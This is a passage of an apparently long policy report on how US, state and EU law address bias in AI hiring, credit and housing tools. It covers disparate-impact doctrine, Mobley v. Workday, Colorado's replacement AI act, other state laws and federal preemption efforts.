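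The applicant first has to show that a particular practice causes a disparity. The call centre's impact ratio is 0.76 and z is 5.4, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The applicant must also isolate the practice responsible, and a hiring system may contain a parser, a ranking model, a filter and a cut-off. If an expert reruns the applications without the model's penalty for employment gaps and the ratio rises to 0.90, the penalty is the likely cause. Title VII lets a court treat the whole process as one practice if its elements can't be separated for analysis, which could help applicants who face an opaque model. The call centre can't defend the tool by showing that its interviewers later hired enough women to even out the totals, because the Supreme Court rejected that defence in *Connecticut v. Teal* in 1982.

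The call centre then has to prove that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. Its records might show that 70% of employees with high scores stayed for a year, compared with 50% of those with low scores. A vendor's assurance that the model works well for other clients would be much weaker evidence. A tool that predicts nothing useful about the job should fail this test, whatever its developer intended.

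Even if the call centre succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that it refused to adopt an alternative with a smaller disparity. Suppose the model without the gap penalty ranks pairs of employees correctly 73% of the time instead of 74%. The Office of Legal Counsel says an alternative must be "equally effective", so the loss of one percentage point could defeat the claim. Those words don't appear in the statute. It refers courts to the law on alternatives as it stood on June 4, 1989, but the Supreme Court had used similar wording before that date. Few applicants could prove that a suitable alternative existed without an expert who has access to the model.

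The tests for age and disability are different. The Age Discrimination in Employment Act (ADEA) protects people aged 40 and over, but an employer can defend a disparity by proving that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age, and it doesn't have to consider alternatives. The Americans with Disabilities Act forbids unjustified criteria that tend to screen out even one person with a disability, so that person may not need to show an impact ratio.

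### Credit, housing and European law

Tenants and borrowers have had similar protection on weaker legal foundations. The Fair Housing Act does not mention disparate impact, but the Supreme Court held in *Inclusive Communities* (2015) that the act covers it. A landlord whose screening software rejects Black applicants more often may therefore have to justify using it. In credit, disparate-impact liability rested mainly on Regulation B, the federal rules that implement the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA). Credit disparities are also harder to measure. With exceptions such as mortgages, lenders may not ask about race, so analysts often estimate it from surnames and addresses.

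Under European Union law, indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral criterion or practice would put people with a protected trait at a particular disadvantage, unless the practice is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. Because the definition covers practices that "would put" people at a disadvantage, a claimant doesn't always need statistics. Because the practice must be necessary, the employer has to address alternatives in its defence, whereas in the United States the applicant has to identify them.

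European courts can also hold secrecy against an employer. In *Danfoss* (1989), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that if a pay system is completely opaque and women earn less on average, the employer must prove that the system doesn't discriminate. In *Meister* (2012), the same court ruled that a rejected applicant has no right to see the employer's files, but that a refusal to disclose anything can count as evidence of discrimination. In 2020, a court in Bologna, Italy, applied the law on indirect discrimination to an algorithm that the food delivery company Deliveroo used to rank its riders. The algorithm lowered the rankings of riders who missed booked shifts, whatever the reason. The court decided that this discriminated against riders who were on strike and awarded the unions €50,000.

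### Mobley v. Workday

*Mobley v. Workday* is the main American test of whether vendors are liable. Derek Mobley, who is Black and over 40 and has anxiety and depression, sued the software company Workday in 2023. According to HR Dive (2026), he alleged that companies using its screening tools had turned him down for more than 100 positions. No court has decided whether Workday's tools discriminate. The rulings so far concern which claims may proceed, who may join them and what evidence Workday must produce.

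Mobley relies on Title VII's definition of an employer, which includes an employer's agents. He does not claim that Workday was his prospective employer, according to the employment law blog Law and the Workplace. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in Northern California allowed the agent theory to proceed. She found it plausible that employers had delegated to Workday the task of deciding whom to reject, which they traditionally did themselves. A company that only sold them a spreadsheet would not be their agent, even if they used it to sort applicants. Lin dismissed Mobley's claim of intentional discrimination but let his disparate impact claim proceed, according to the law review article *Help Wanted, Screened by Algorithms*.

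In May 2025, Lin preliminarily certified an age-discrimination collective action, a type of lawsuit that people with similar claims can choose to join. She found that the people it covered had enough in common because Workday's system had allegedly scored, sorted, ranked or screened all of them, according to Akin's *District Court Grants Preliminary Certification of Collective Action for Discrimination Claim* (2025). The test was lenient, since Lin refused Workday's request for a higher standard of evidence and relied on the allegations in the complaint (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). More than 15,000 people have joined.

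In March 2026, Lin ruled that the ADEA lets job applicants, as well as employees, bring disparate-impact claims. Workday had cited contrary decisions by federal appeals courts in two other circuits. In June, she allowed claims under California civil rights law because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its headquarters in California, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. In July, she refused to let Workday appeal the age ruling immediately because that would not end the case sooner, according to Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026). Workday could still raise the question after a final judgment, and the contrary appeals court decisions give it a real chance of winning.

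In March, Lin dismissed one plaintiff's claim of physical disability discrimination because the complaint did not describe how the tools had disadvantaged people with such disabilities. She allowed a revision, and the new complaint alleged that the tools used employment gaps and medical leave, which are proxies for illnesses such as cancer and asthma. Workday told HR Dive that its tools are not trained to use or identify race, age or disability. This answers a claim of disparate treatment better than one of disparate impact, because the tools could still rely on proxies.

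The plaintiffs now want nationwide classes on race, sex, age and disability. On November 10, 2026, Workday asked Judge Lin to refuse them and to break up the age collective, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday said the lawsuit concerned three separate features, built by two companies and configured by each employer, and that there was no evidence its AI had scored the overwhelming majority of the 15,000 people. The applicants' statements described the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not.

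The first two arguments are serious, because a disparity at one employer may not exist at another. The comparison of employers proves little, since most applications end in rejection or silence with or without AI. To find a disparity, the plaintiffs' expert would have had to compare how often older and younger applicants were rejected or heard nothing, but the data the plaintiffs had obtained contained no ages. Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

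### Who holds the evidence

The missing ages are part of a wider problem, since rejected applicants rarely know even whether software scored them. Plaintiffs can often get such facts through discovery, when each side must hand over relevant evidence. But Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler decided on May 29, 2026 that Workday did not have to produce its clients' applicant records. Clients own these records under Workday's contracts, according to CDF Labor Law (2026). Yet some of these clients told the plaintiffs to get the records from Workday (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*).

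Beeler also let Workday keep its bias tests secret. Attorney-client privilege normally protects confidential legal advice, and she extended it to the test data because Workday's lawyers had selected the data to give such advice. Workday had publicly stated in an "AI Fact Sheet" that it tests for bias, but Beeler ruled that doing so did not waive the privilege. A vendor can therefore advertise that it tests for bias and withhold the results from people who say they were harmed.

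One argument for this protection is that companies may investigate more honestly if they don't have to hand the results to their opponents. Without it, an internal audit that finds a disparity can become the best evidence against the company that did it. In an age discrimination case, evidence that an employer knew it was breaking the law, or recklessly ignored the possibility, can double the back pay.

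But the conditions for keeping the privilege can make the tool harder to fix. According to the law firm Houston Harbaugh, Workday told the court that it gave access to the tests and their results only to people who needed them for legal advice. Beeler also relied on Workday's statements that it had not used the tests for business purposes or given the data to a regulator. If the engineers who can change a model don't learn about its disparities, the testing doesn't help applicants. Maatman and colleagues, whose firm advises employers, recommend putting lawyers in charge of bias testing, so more companies may adopt this arrangement.

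Credit law offers a more useful but narrow protection. A lender can keep some voluntary tests confidential if it corrects any likely violation they reveal. This covers tests that create new information, such as sending in people who pose as borrowers, but not statistical analysis of existing loan files. A similar rule for hiring software would have to cover statistical analysis to be of much use.

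### Consumer-reporting law and state investigators

The applicants in *Kistler v. Eightfold* avoid much of this evidence problem because they don't have to prove a disparity. They sued the hiring platform in January 2026 under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a 1970 law that also covers background checks, and similar California law. They allege that Eightfold collected personal information from unverified outside sources and ranked applicants by "likelihood of success" without their knowledge or consent. Eightfold has said it uses data from candidates and its customers and does not scrape social media.

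If Eightfold's rankings count as consumer reports, an employer must tell applicants about them and get written permission. Before rejecting someone because of a report, the employer must give them a copy so they have a chance to correct mistakes. A deliberate or reckless violation can cost $100 to $1,000 per person, even if the applicant can't prove any financial loss. The main legal question is whether Eightfold is assembling reports about people for employers or just providing software for employers to analyse their own applicants.

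If the applicants won, hidden scoring would become riskier, but the scores would not necessarily become fairer. A report can be completely accurate about a woman's career break and still contribute to an unjustified disparity. The main benefit of a win for preventing bias would be that applicants could find out a tool had scored them, which they need to know before they can bring other claims.

State attorneys general have another advantage, the power to demand documents before they sue. In July 2025, Massachusetts's attorney general, Andrea Joy Campbell, announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student loan company. Campbell alleged that Earnest's lending model had used the average default rate at each applicant's college, and that this disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. Applicants with good finances could get a worse score if their college had a high default rate. Campbell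 also alleged that until 2023 Earnest had automatically rejected some applicants based on immigration status, and that it had failed to test its models for disparate impact.

The settlement requires Earnest to set up a system for overseeing its models, test them for unfair outcomes and report to the attorney general. This goes further than compensation because someone outside the company will check whether Earnest complies. The settlement does not set a precedent, since no court ruled on the allegations.

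### The federal retreat from disparate impact

Federal agencies have been withdrawing from this kind of enforcement. Executive Order 14281, which President Donald Trump signed on April 23, 2025, directs them to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible, according to Orrick's *HUD moves to eliminate disparate impact rules under Fair Housing Act* (2026). The EEOC, the federal employment regulator, backed Mobley earlier in the case and cited its own guidance on hiring algorithms, but later deleted that guidance, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. In September 2025, the EEOC told its staff to close the remaining complaints that relied on disparate impact alone.

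The June 2026 memo from the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on law, went further. It concluded that courts should read Title VII as covering only practices that indicate a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. In July, the EEOC (2026) proposed to stop requiring employers to file demographic reports on their workforces. Its 2–1 vote only began the process of changing the rules, according to the law firm Seyfarth. Beeler had ordered Workday to hand over its own demographic reports because the company uses its AI tools to hire its own staff.

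The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD, 2026) proposed in January to remove its disparate-impact rules and leave the issue to the courts. It had announced the previous September that it would prioritise intentional discrimination, according to the National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability*.

The change to credit rules took effect on July 21, 2026. Regulation B now states that ECOA "does not provide that the 'effects test' applies", as quoted in Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy Groups and Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule* (2026). "Effects test" is another name for disparate impact. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) received about 64,500 comments on its proposal, most of them opposed, according to Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact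 liability provisions* (2026).

Two lawsuits are challenging the credit rule. According to Consumer Finance Monitor, the National Fair Housing Alliance and others sued in Washington in May but did not ask the judge to suspend the rule during the case, and written arguments will continue until January 12, 2027. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second lawsuit on October 29 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

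| | Main basis for disparate-impact liability | Federal change |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | Title VII, as Congress amended it in 1991 | Agencies have stopped pursuing these claims, and a June 2026 memo reads the law narrowly |
| Housing | A 2015 Supreme Court decision | HUD proposed in January 2026 to remove its rules |
| Credit | Regulation B | The CFPB removed the effects test in July 2026 |

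### Is disparate impact constitutional?

The Office of Legal Counsel argues that disparate-impact liability pushes employers to discriminate. If an employer risks a lawsuit whenever groups pass a test at different rates, it has a reason to hire by race until the numbers match. The Office says the government can't make employers do indirectly what the Constitution forbids the government to do itself. The Supreme Court expressed a similar concern in *Inclusive Communities*, warning that liability based solely on a statistical disparity would raise serious constitutional questions.

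The administration also argues on grounds of merit that the law should guarantee equal opportunity, not equal outcomes. The Office of Legal Counsel regards aptitude tests, SAT scores and background checks as presumptively job-related. It considers the older guidelines so demanding that employers may abandon useful tests. Those guidelines list 34 "essential" items that an employer must document for a study comparing test scores with job performance.

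Defenders of disparate impact reply that the law has never required equal outcomes, because an employer can keep a test that produces a disparity if it proves that the test is necessary for the business. Congress put that burden on employers in 1991, and presuming that most tests are job-related comes close to reversing it. The memo's focus on likely intent is also hard to reconcile with *Griggs*, in which the Supreme Court found a violation even though the lower courts had found no discriminatory intent. The Office of Legal Counsel answers that there were good reasons to suspect intent, since Duke Power introduced its written test on the day Title VII took effect. That may explain the result in *Griggs*, but not the Court's statement that good intentions do not excuse unnecessary barriers.

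The office's claim that nearly every hiring practice has a disparate impact is true only if very small differences count. In the pymetrics data, about 11% of the positions with enough data on Black applicants showed adverse impact against them after correction for chance. Other vendors' tools may do worse, but that figure isn't evidence that employers must either hire by quota or face liability for everything they do.

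The dispute matters more for software, because a law that punishes only intent would not cover most of the bias in hiring tools. National Mortgage News' *CFPB sued over new rule that would weaken fair-lending laws* reports that, under the new credit rule, federal enforcers could not penalise lenders for unintentional discrimination by automated models. The plaintiffs in the Washington case include BLDS and SolasAI, which sell services for finding such bias and would lose business if lenders stopped testing. Their financial interest doesn't refute their argument, and it is some evidence that fear of liability persuades lenders to pay for tests.

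The administration's case is stronger in credit than in employment. ECOA does not contain the wording that usually supports disparate-impact claims, and according to Consumer Finance Monitor, the Supreme Court may well side with the CFPB. The main counterargument is that congressional committees endorsed the effects test in the 1970s and the government accepted it for almost fifty years. In employment, a court that followed the memo would have to narrow a test that Congress wrote into the statute. That is less likely but quite possible, because the Supreme Court recently narrowed part of the Voting Rights Act on similar grounds.

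### What the executive branch cannot repeal

An executive order or legal memo can change what federal agencies do, but only Congress can amend Title VII, and judges don't have to follow the memo. *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional* (Zheliabovskii, 2026) notes that applicants can still bring their own disparate-impact claims. They must first file a complaint with the EEOC, usually within 180 or 300 days of the rejection, but they can sue even if the EEOC declines to act. States can also enforce their own discrimination laws. The memo explicitly excludes age discrimination from its analysis, so it doesn't affect the largest certified part of *Mobley*.

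Nixon Peabody's *HUD rescinds disparate impact regulations* (2026) explains that housing claims also continue under the 2015 Supreme Court decision. Credit claims are more at risk because ECOA protects lenders that rely in good faith on an official rule, even if a court later strikes the rule down. A borrower harmed while the new Regulation B is in force might therefore have no federal disparate-impact claim, even if the groups challenging the rule win.

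The right to sue is also less useful without a federal agency's help. The EEOC can investigate at no cost to the applicant and demand an employer's records. An applicant who sues alone needs a lawyer and a statistician before anyone knows whether there is a disparity. Private lawsuits will therefore probably concentrate on large vendors such as Workday, where one case can cover enough people to pay for the legal and statistical work.

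### When fixing a disparity is itself discrimination

An employer that finds a disparity can also face a lawsuit for correcting it. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven, Connecticut, discarded the results of a fire department promotion exam because White candidates had done better than others. The Supreme Court ruled that this was disparate treatment because the city lacked a "strong basis in evidence" that keeping the results would make it liable for disparate impact.

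Under this standard, the call centre couldn't throw out its scores just because the impact ratio was 0.76. It would also need strong evidence that the tool wasn't job-related, or that the centre had rejected an equally good alternative with a smaller disparity. Without that evidence, applicants who had expected interviews under the original scores would have a good claim against the centre.

The Court distinguished this from designing a fair test in advance, which Title VII allows. An employer that compares several models before anyone applies does not take an interview away from anyone. The legal risk of correcting a disparity therefore depends heavily on the method and the timing:

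| Correction | Legal position for race or sex |
|---|---|
| Adding points or lowering the cut-off for one group | Title VII expressly forbids this |
| Discarding results after people have applied | Lawful only with strong evidence that keeping them would violate the law |
| Weighting training data by group | Unsettled, because the developer uses the trait in training but the model may not use it to score applicants |
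| Choosing a model with a smaller disparity before use | Probably lawful, but open to challenge if race or sex was the motive |
| Removing a variable that predicts nothing about the job | Low risk, because the employer has a business reason |

The Office of Legal Counsel's position would make the fourth of these riskier. It argues that even a neutral change is intentional discrimination if the purpose is to alter the racial balance. But it also accepts that refusing an equally effective alternative with a smaller disparity can be evidence of discrimination. An employer could therefore face liability for rejecting the model with the smaller disparity, or for choosing it for that reason. The safest response is probably to look for models that both predict performance better and reduce the disparity, and to record the business reasons for the choice.

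On June 29, 2026, the EEOC also rescinded 1979 guidelines that had encouraged voluntary affirmative action. Employers that correct disparities can no longer use good-faith reliance on those guidelines as a defence, according to Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026), so some may decide it is safer not to measure disparities. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the June memo complicates the decision whether to continue testing. Stopping would be risky, because private and state claims remain and an employer that doesn't test can't prepare a defence.

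Age and disability are easier to deal with. Federal law lets employers favour older workers over younger ones, and people without disabilities can't sue because an employer favoured a disabled person. If the call centre's tool disadvantaged applicants over 60, the call centre could lower the cut-off for them with little risk under federal law, although some states also protect younger workers.

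## State laws in the United States: from preventing discrimination to giving notice

Discrimination lawsuits come after the harm, and few rejected applicants can bring one. In 2024 Colorado became the first state to pass a broad law requiring companies to look for discrimination in their AI systems even if no one had complained. The legislature replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect. The new law mainly requires companies to tell people when software has influenced a decision about them and to let them challenge the result.

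### Colorado's first attempt

The 2024 act, SB 24-205, covered "high-risk" AI systems, those that were a substantial factor in decisions about jobs, loans, housing, health care and similar matters. The act required developers and deployers to use reasonable care to protect people from known or foreseeable risks of "algorithmic discrimination", which included unlawful disparate impact. According to Plural Policy's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a developer that met the act's more specific duties would have been presumed to have used reasonable care, though the attorney general could try to rebut that presumption.

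A developer had to tell its customers how it had evaluated the system for discrimination. A deployer had to run a risk management programme, which could follow NIST's framework, and complete an impact assessment every year and after any substantial change to the system. If the deployer discovered that the system had caused discrimination, it had 90 days to tell the attorney general. Anyone the deployer rejected was entitled to the reasons, a chance to correct wrong data and, where technically feasible, an appeal to a human.

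The act set no maximum disparity and did not specify a test. Companies would have assessed themselves and could have kept the assessments private unless the attorney general asked for them, so a company could have done its assessment carelessly. Still, most companies would have had to look for disparities and record what they found where a regulator could read it.

### What SB 26-189 requires

Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, on May 14, 2026, and it applies to decisions made from January 1, 2027. It covers software whose output is more than a trivial factor in a decision and affects the outcome, which makes it much broader than New York City's audit law. If the call centre gives its software, a typing test and an interview a third of the weight each, Colorado's law covers the software but New York City's does not.

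Before using the software, the deployer must disclose that it will do so, and a prominent link on the application page is enough. Within 30 days of an unfavourable decision, the deployer must describe the software's role in plain language and explain how to request more information, including who developed the software and what kinds of personal data it used. The rejected person can then ask to correct factual errors and have a human reconsider the decision. The reviewer must have training and the authority to overturn the decision, must look at the original evidence and may not simply defer to the software. But the deployer has to offer this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The developer and the deployer must both keep records for three years.

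Developers must give deployers instructions and describe the system's known limitations and risks. The act does not require developers to look for limitations or risks, so a developer that never tests for bias has less to disclose than one that does.

If a court finds discrimination under existing state law, the act also divides liability between developer and deployer according to their share of the fault, and makes the developer responsible only for uses it intended or contracted for. If a court awarded rejected applicants $420,000 and found the vendor 60% at fault, the vendor would owe $252,000. It couldn't use its contract to shift that amount to the call centre, because the act voids such clauses. These rules could matter a good deal, since vendors are usually the only ones who can fix a model, and federal courts are still working out in *Mobley v. Workday* whether vendors are liable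 at all.

Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties. Until 2030, companies generally get 60 days to correct a violation before facing a lawsuit, unless they broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. For the budget year ending in June 2027, legislators gave the Department of Law $46,190 to implement the act, assuming it would need 0.4 of an extra employee.

### One applicant under both laws

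Suppose a woman who spent two years at home with a child applies for a job at a call centre in Denver. The centre's hiring software penalises gaps in employment, which lowers the selection rate for women, and it rejects her.

| | 2024 act | SB 26-189 |
|---|---|---|
| Before she applies | The call centre assesses the risk of discrimination and may discover the gap penalty | The vendor discloses the limitations it knows about |
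| When she applies | She gets notice of the software | She gets notice of the software |
| After the rejection | She gets reasons, can correct errors and can appeal | She gets an explanation, can correct errors and can request human review |
| In later years | The call centre repeats its assessment and reports any discrimination it finds | The call centre keeps its records |
| If she sues | Existing discrimination law applies | Existing discrimination law applies, with fault divided between the companies |

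The 2024 act already provided for notice, correction and appeal. The legislature kept these protections, which rely on applicants to raise problems, and removed most of the duties on companies to look for them. A competent assessment under the old act could have caught the gap penalty before she applied, and the company could then have fixed it for every woman at once. Now the first likely chance to catch it comes after she is rejected, and only if she pursues the matter.

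The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), the August draft of the rules that will implement the act, would require the employer to tell her the principal reasons for the rejection, and a reference to the employer's "internal standards" would not be specific enough. The employer would also have to disclose any score that was a principal reason, and identify any inference the software drew about her and the data behind it. The department revised the draft in October and has to adopt final rules by January 1.

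Her employment gap is real, so there is nothing to correct, and the act expressly excludes scores and predictions from the right to correction. Correction would be the right remedy if the gap were a mistake, perhaps because the parser misread the dates on a foreign CV. She can ask for human review, and a reviewer who sees her excellent typing test may decide to interview her, but one who also counts employment gaps against applicants will probably reject her again.

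A rejected borrower may be better off under the new law because it generally doesn't exempt banks, as the 2024 act did for many of them. However, a lender can meet its notice duties through the rejection notices that federal credit law already requires, if they contain the necessary information.

### Why Colorado changed course

When Governor Polis signed the 2024 act, he urged legislators to "significantly improve" it before it took effect, National Law Review reports. Legislators failed to amend it in the 2025 session and again in a special session that summer, when they only postponed its start date from February to June 2026. A task force convened by Polis then spent six months on a new framework, according to Colorado House Democrats, and SB 26-189 adopted many of the task force's recommendations.

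Companies objected that annual assessments would be expensive and that they couldn't know what "reasonable care" meant for an algorithm. The term was vague, but courts have long applied a duty of reasonable care to doctors and drivers, and the act listed steps that would create a presumption in a company's favour. The cost is harder to judge. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) complains on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that the state has published no quantitative estimate of what even the new, lighter rules will cost. Crenshaw also wants companies to have at least twelve months to comply after the final rules appear.

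Federal pressure mattered too. President Trump's December 2025 executive order on state AI laws singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination. In April 2026 Elon Musk's xAI sued to block the act, and the Justice Department moved to join the case. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) explains that the suit relied on free speech and equal protection, and that the rewrite removed many of the provisions xAI had challenged. No court had ruled on those claims before the rewrite, so the constitutionality of the original act remains unsettled.

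The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) objects that the new law drops the duty of care, the risk programmes, the impact assessments and the reports to the attorney general, and that people can't sue companies for violating it. In October, EPIC and two other consumer groups told the state that parts of the draft rules would let deployers avoid responsibility. But the American Civil Liberties Union of Colorado and a disability coalition testified for the bill, according to the Colorado General Assembly's record of the hearing. They may have preferred a weaker law that would take effect to a stronger one that a court or a later legislature might have eliminated.

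EPIC also complains that many industries are exempt, while the law firm Goodwin's analysis, *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*, describes the new law as covering more financial and health companies than the old one. Both have a point, since lenders are now covered but most decisions by health-care providers about patients are not, and insurers that fall under a separate Colorado statute count as compliant. The act also excludes technologies used for fraud prevention, so a model like the one that selected Dutch parents for benefit checks might fall outside the law, even though it otherwise covers decisions about public benefits.

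### Whether notice and appeal prevent bias

An appeal concerns one person, while a disparity only shows up in a comparison between groups. Suppose the Denver call centre's software advances 500 of 1,000 men and 380 of 1,000 women, an impact ratio of 0.76. If 5% of the rejected applicants appeal and one appeal in five succeeds, 5 more men and 6 more women get through. The ratio is then

38.6% ÷ 50.5% = 0.76

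The appeals helped eleven people but left the disparity unchanged. If all 1,120 rejected applicants appealed with the same success rate, the ratio would rise to 0.84, but the call centre would have to review every rejection by hand, which it bought the software to avoid. Reviewers may also notice nothing odd, because each one reads a file with a real employment gap and has no reason to ask how many other such files belong to women.

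The trade association CCIA (2026) warns that if companies must send notices about minor matters as well as serious ones, requests for human review will swamp them and leave less time for people who have lost a job. This is a sensible argument for limiting notices to decisions that matter. By the same reasoning, reviews will be hasty at companies with thousands of applicants, even if every notice concerns a job.

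Applicants need enough detail to know what to dispute. Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student who filed a comment on the draft rules, argues in Contestability's *Making review rights usable* that people must be able to identify the reasons for a decision and investigate what may be wrong with it. Thornhill proposes that companies also record what their reviewers considered. Such records would help the attorney general tell whether reviewers had reconsidered a decision or simply approved it.

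Notice can still reduce bias indirectly. An employer that has to write "we inferred your socioeconomic status from your address" may decide to remove that variable before anyone applies. Goodwin expects companies to adopt many of the abandoned risk programmes voluntarily, because they will need them to explain decisions and defend against discrimination claims. That seems likely for large vendors with a lot to lose, but less likely for an employer that expects no lawsuit. According to Crenshaw, the attorney general's office has said that it will at first concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations".

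Notices can also reveal a pattern if somebody collects them. A childminding agency in Eindhoven helped expose the Dutch scandal because it knew many affected families, and a lawyer with fifty rejection letters citing employment gaps would have a similar lead. The letters would also include instructions for requesting the name of the software, which rejected applicants often can't find out today. But the lawyer could not tell from the letters how many men with gaps the employer rejected or how many women it accepted. Those figures would have to come from the employer's records, and the act does not require employers to record applicants' race or sex.

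Notice requirements have been tested for longer in lending. American lenders have had to give rejected borrowers reasons since the 1970s, yet the case against the student lender Earnest still required an attorney general with the power to demand documents. Notice and appeal work well for correcting individual errors and can help people start a lawsuit, but they are a poor substitute for measuring selection rates.

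### California, Illinois and Texas

Other states have chosen different combinations of duties and penalties. None of the four states discussed here requires employers to commission a bias audit, as New York City does, but some give employers a strong reason to test for bias anyway.

California's Civil Rights Council changed the state's employment discrimination rules, effective October 1, 2025. The rules confirm that employers may not use an automated system that discriminates, including through disparate impact. In a lawsuit, a court can consider whether the employer tested for bias, how good and how recent the tests were, what they found and how the employer responded. A lack of testing can count against the employer. Employers must also keep the relevant data for four years, so plaintiffs can analyse it. Applicants can sue after filing a complaint with the state's Civil Rights Department.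 An employer that wants to rely on its tests will generally have to disclose them, which makes withholding them under attorney-client privilege, as Workday did, less attractive.

California's privacy agency has written separate rules on automated decisions, which apply from January 1, 2027. They cover only larger businesses and those that handle a lot of personal data. They also apply only if the software substantially replaces human judgment (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). If a recruiter reads every file, understands the software's score and can overrule it, the California rules do not apply, but Colorado's law still can. Covered businesses must explain the system before they use it and let people opt out or appeal to a human. They must also carry out risk assessments, where they can consider discrimination among other harms.

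Under a significant exception for hiring, an employer can refuse both the opt-out and the appeal if it uses the software solely to assess whether applicants can do the job, and the software works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. It would be hard to show that the software works or that it doesn't discriminate without testing it, so the exception rewards employers that test. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) points out that the rules, unlike Colorado's, put no documentation duties on developers, so an employer may have trouble getting the evidence from its vendor.

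An amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act took effect on January 1, 2026. Employers may not use AI that has the effect of discriminating, even unintentionally, in hiring, promotion or dismissal, and may not use zip codes as a proxy for a protected group. They must also tell workers and applicants that they use AI for these decisions. The law doesn't require testing, but an employer that doesn't test its AI can't know whether it is complying. Applicants can file a complaint with the state and then go to court.

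The Texas law, which took effect on the same day, forbids developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. A disparate impact alone does not prove intent. The Denver employer's gap penalty would almost certainly be lawful under the act unless someone had adopted it to exclude women, although the employer could still face a claim under federal employment law. Only the Texas attorney general can enforce the act. A company has a defence if it discovers a violation through its own testing and otherwise follows a recognised framework such as NIST's, but this does little for employers who were already unlikely to be accused of intentional discrimination.

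| | In effect from | Role of bias testing | Who can bring a case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | January 1, 2027 | Not required | Attorney general |
| California, employment rules | October 1, 2025 | Not required, but counts as evidence | Applicants and the state |
| California, privacy rules | January 1, 2027 | Not required, but helps to justify the hiring exception | Privacy agency and attorney general |
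| Illinois | January 1, 2026 | Not required, but helps to avoid liability | Applicants and the state |
| Texas | January 1, 2026 | Not required, but can support a defence | Attorney general |

California's employment rules seem to be the best of these approaches to preventing bias. They cover unintentional discrimination, give employers a reason to test and act on the results, and let people who were harmed enforce them. No study has yet shown that the rules have reduced disparities, and an employer that thinks a lawsuit is unlikely may still decide not to pay for testing or fixes.

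### Federal attempts to override state laws

The federal government has spent a year trying to limit such laws, but Congress has not yet passed a statute to do so. Executive Order 14365, which Trump signed on December 11, 2025, directed the attorney general to create a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. It also denied some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a policy statement under which a federal regulatory scheme would override laws like Colorado's wherever they conflict with it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

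EPIC argues that neither the president nor the commission can cancel a state law. It is right about the president's order, which binds federal agencies but not states. The commission has a slightly stronger case, because federal law overrides conflicting state law. But a policy statement is only the agency's opinion about whether a conflict exists, and a court would have to agree. As of early December, state AI laws remain in force except where state legislatures have changed them, as Colorado's did.

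Congress could override some state AI laws. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would have overridden state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The draft covered laws on AI development (GovTech, *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years*, 2026). Their current bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from imposing new requirements on AI developers for risk disclosure, third-party audits and incident reporting. It would preserve rules for deployers and laws that apply generally. California's employment rules and the Illinois discrimination law would probably survive, since both apply general discrimination law to employers.

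Colorado's requirement that developers disclose known risks and Illinois's requirement that developers of the most capable models hire outside auditors are more exposed to federal preemption. On November 19, Trahan proposed a softer form of preemption that would let state laws stand if they protect people more than the federal law does. That version has a better chance of passing than it did in June because Democrats take control of the House in January. Judges would have to decide whether a state law that relies on notices protects people more than a federal law that relies on something else.

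## The European Union: requirements before a system reaches the market

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of hiring software to look for bias before they sell it, even if nobody has complained, a duty that Colorado dropped. Smuha's *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689* contrasts this binding law with the ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations that most regulators have issued. But the duties for hiring software won't apply until December 2, 2027, because the EU postponed them in July 2026.

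The Act's method comes from product safety law. Before a company sells a toy or a lift in the EU, it has to show that the product meets legal requirements and put a CE mark on it. The manufacturer carries most of the responsibility because it can remove a hazard for all buyers at once. This suits hiring software in that the vendor is usually the only party able to fix the model. But unlike a choking hazard in a toy, bias in a hiring tool can depend on where the tool is used. The same tool can treat women fairly at one company and badly at another that has different applicants and a stricter cut-off.

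### One hiring tool, from design to sale

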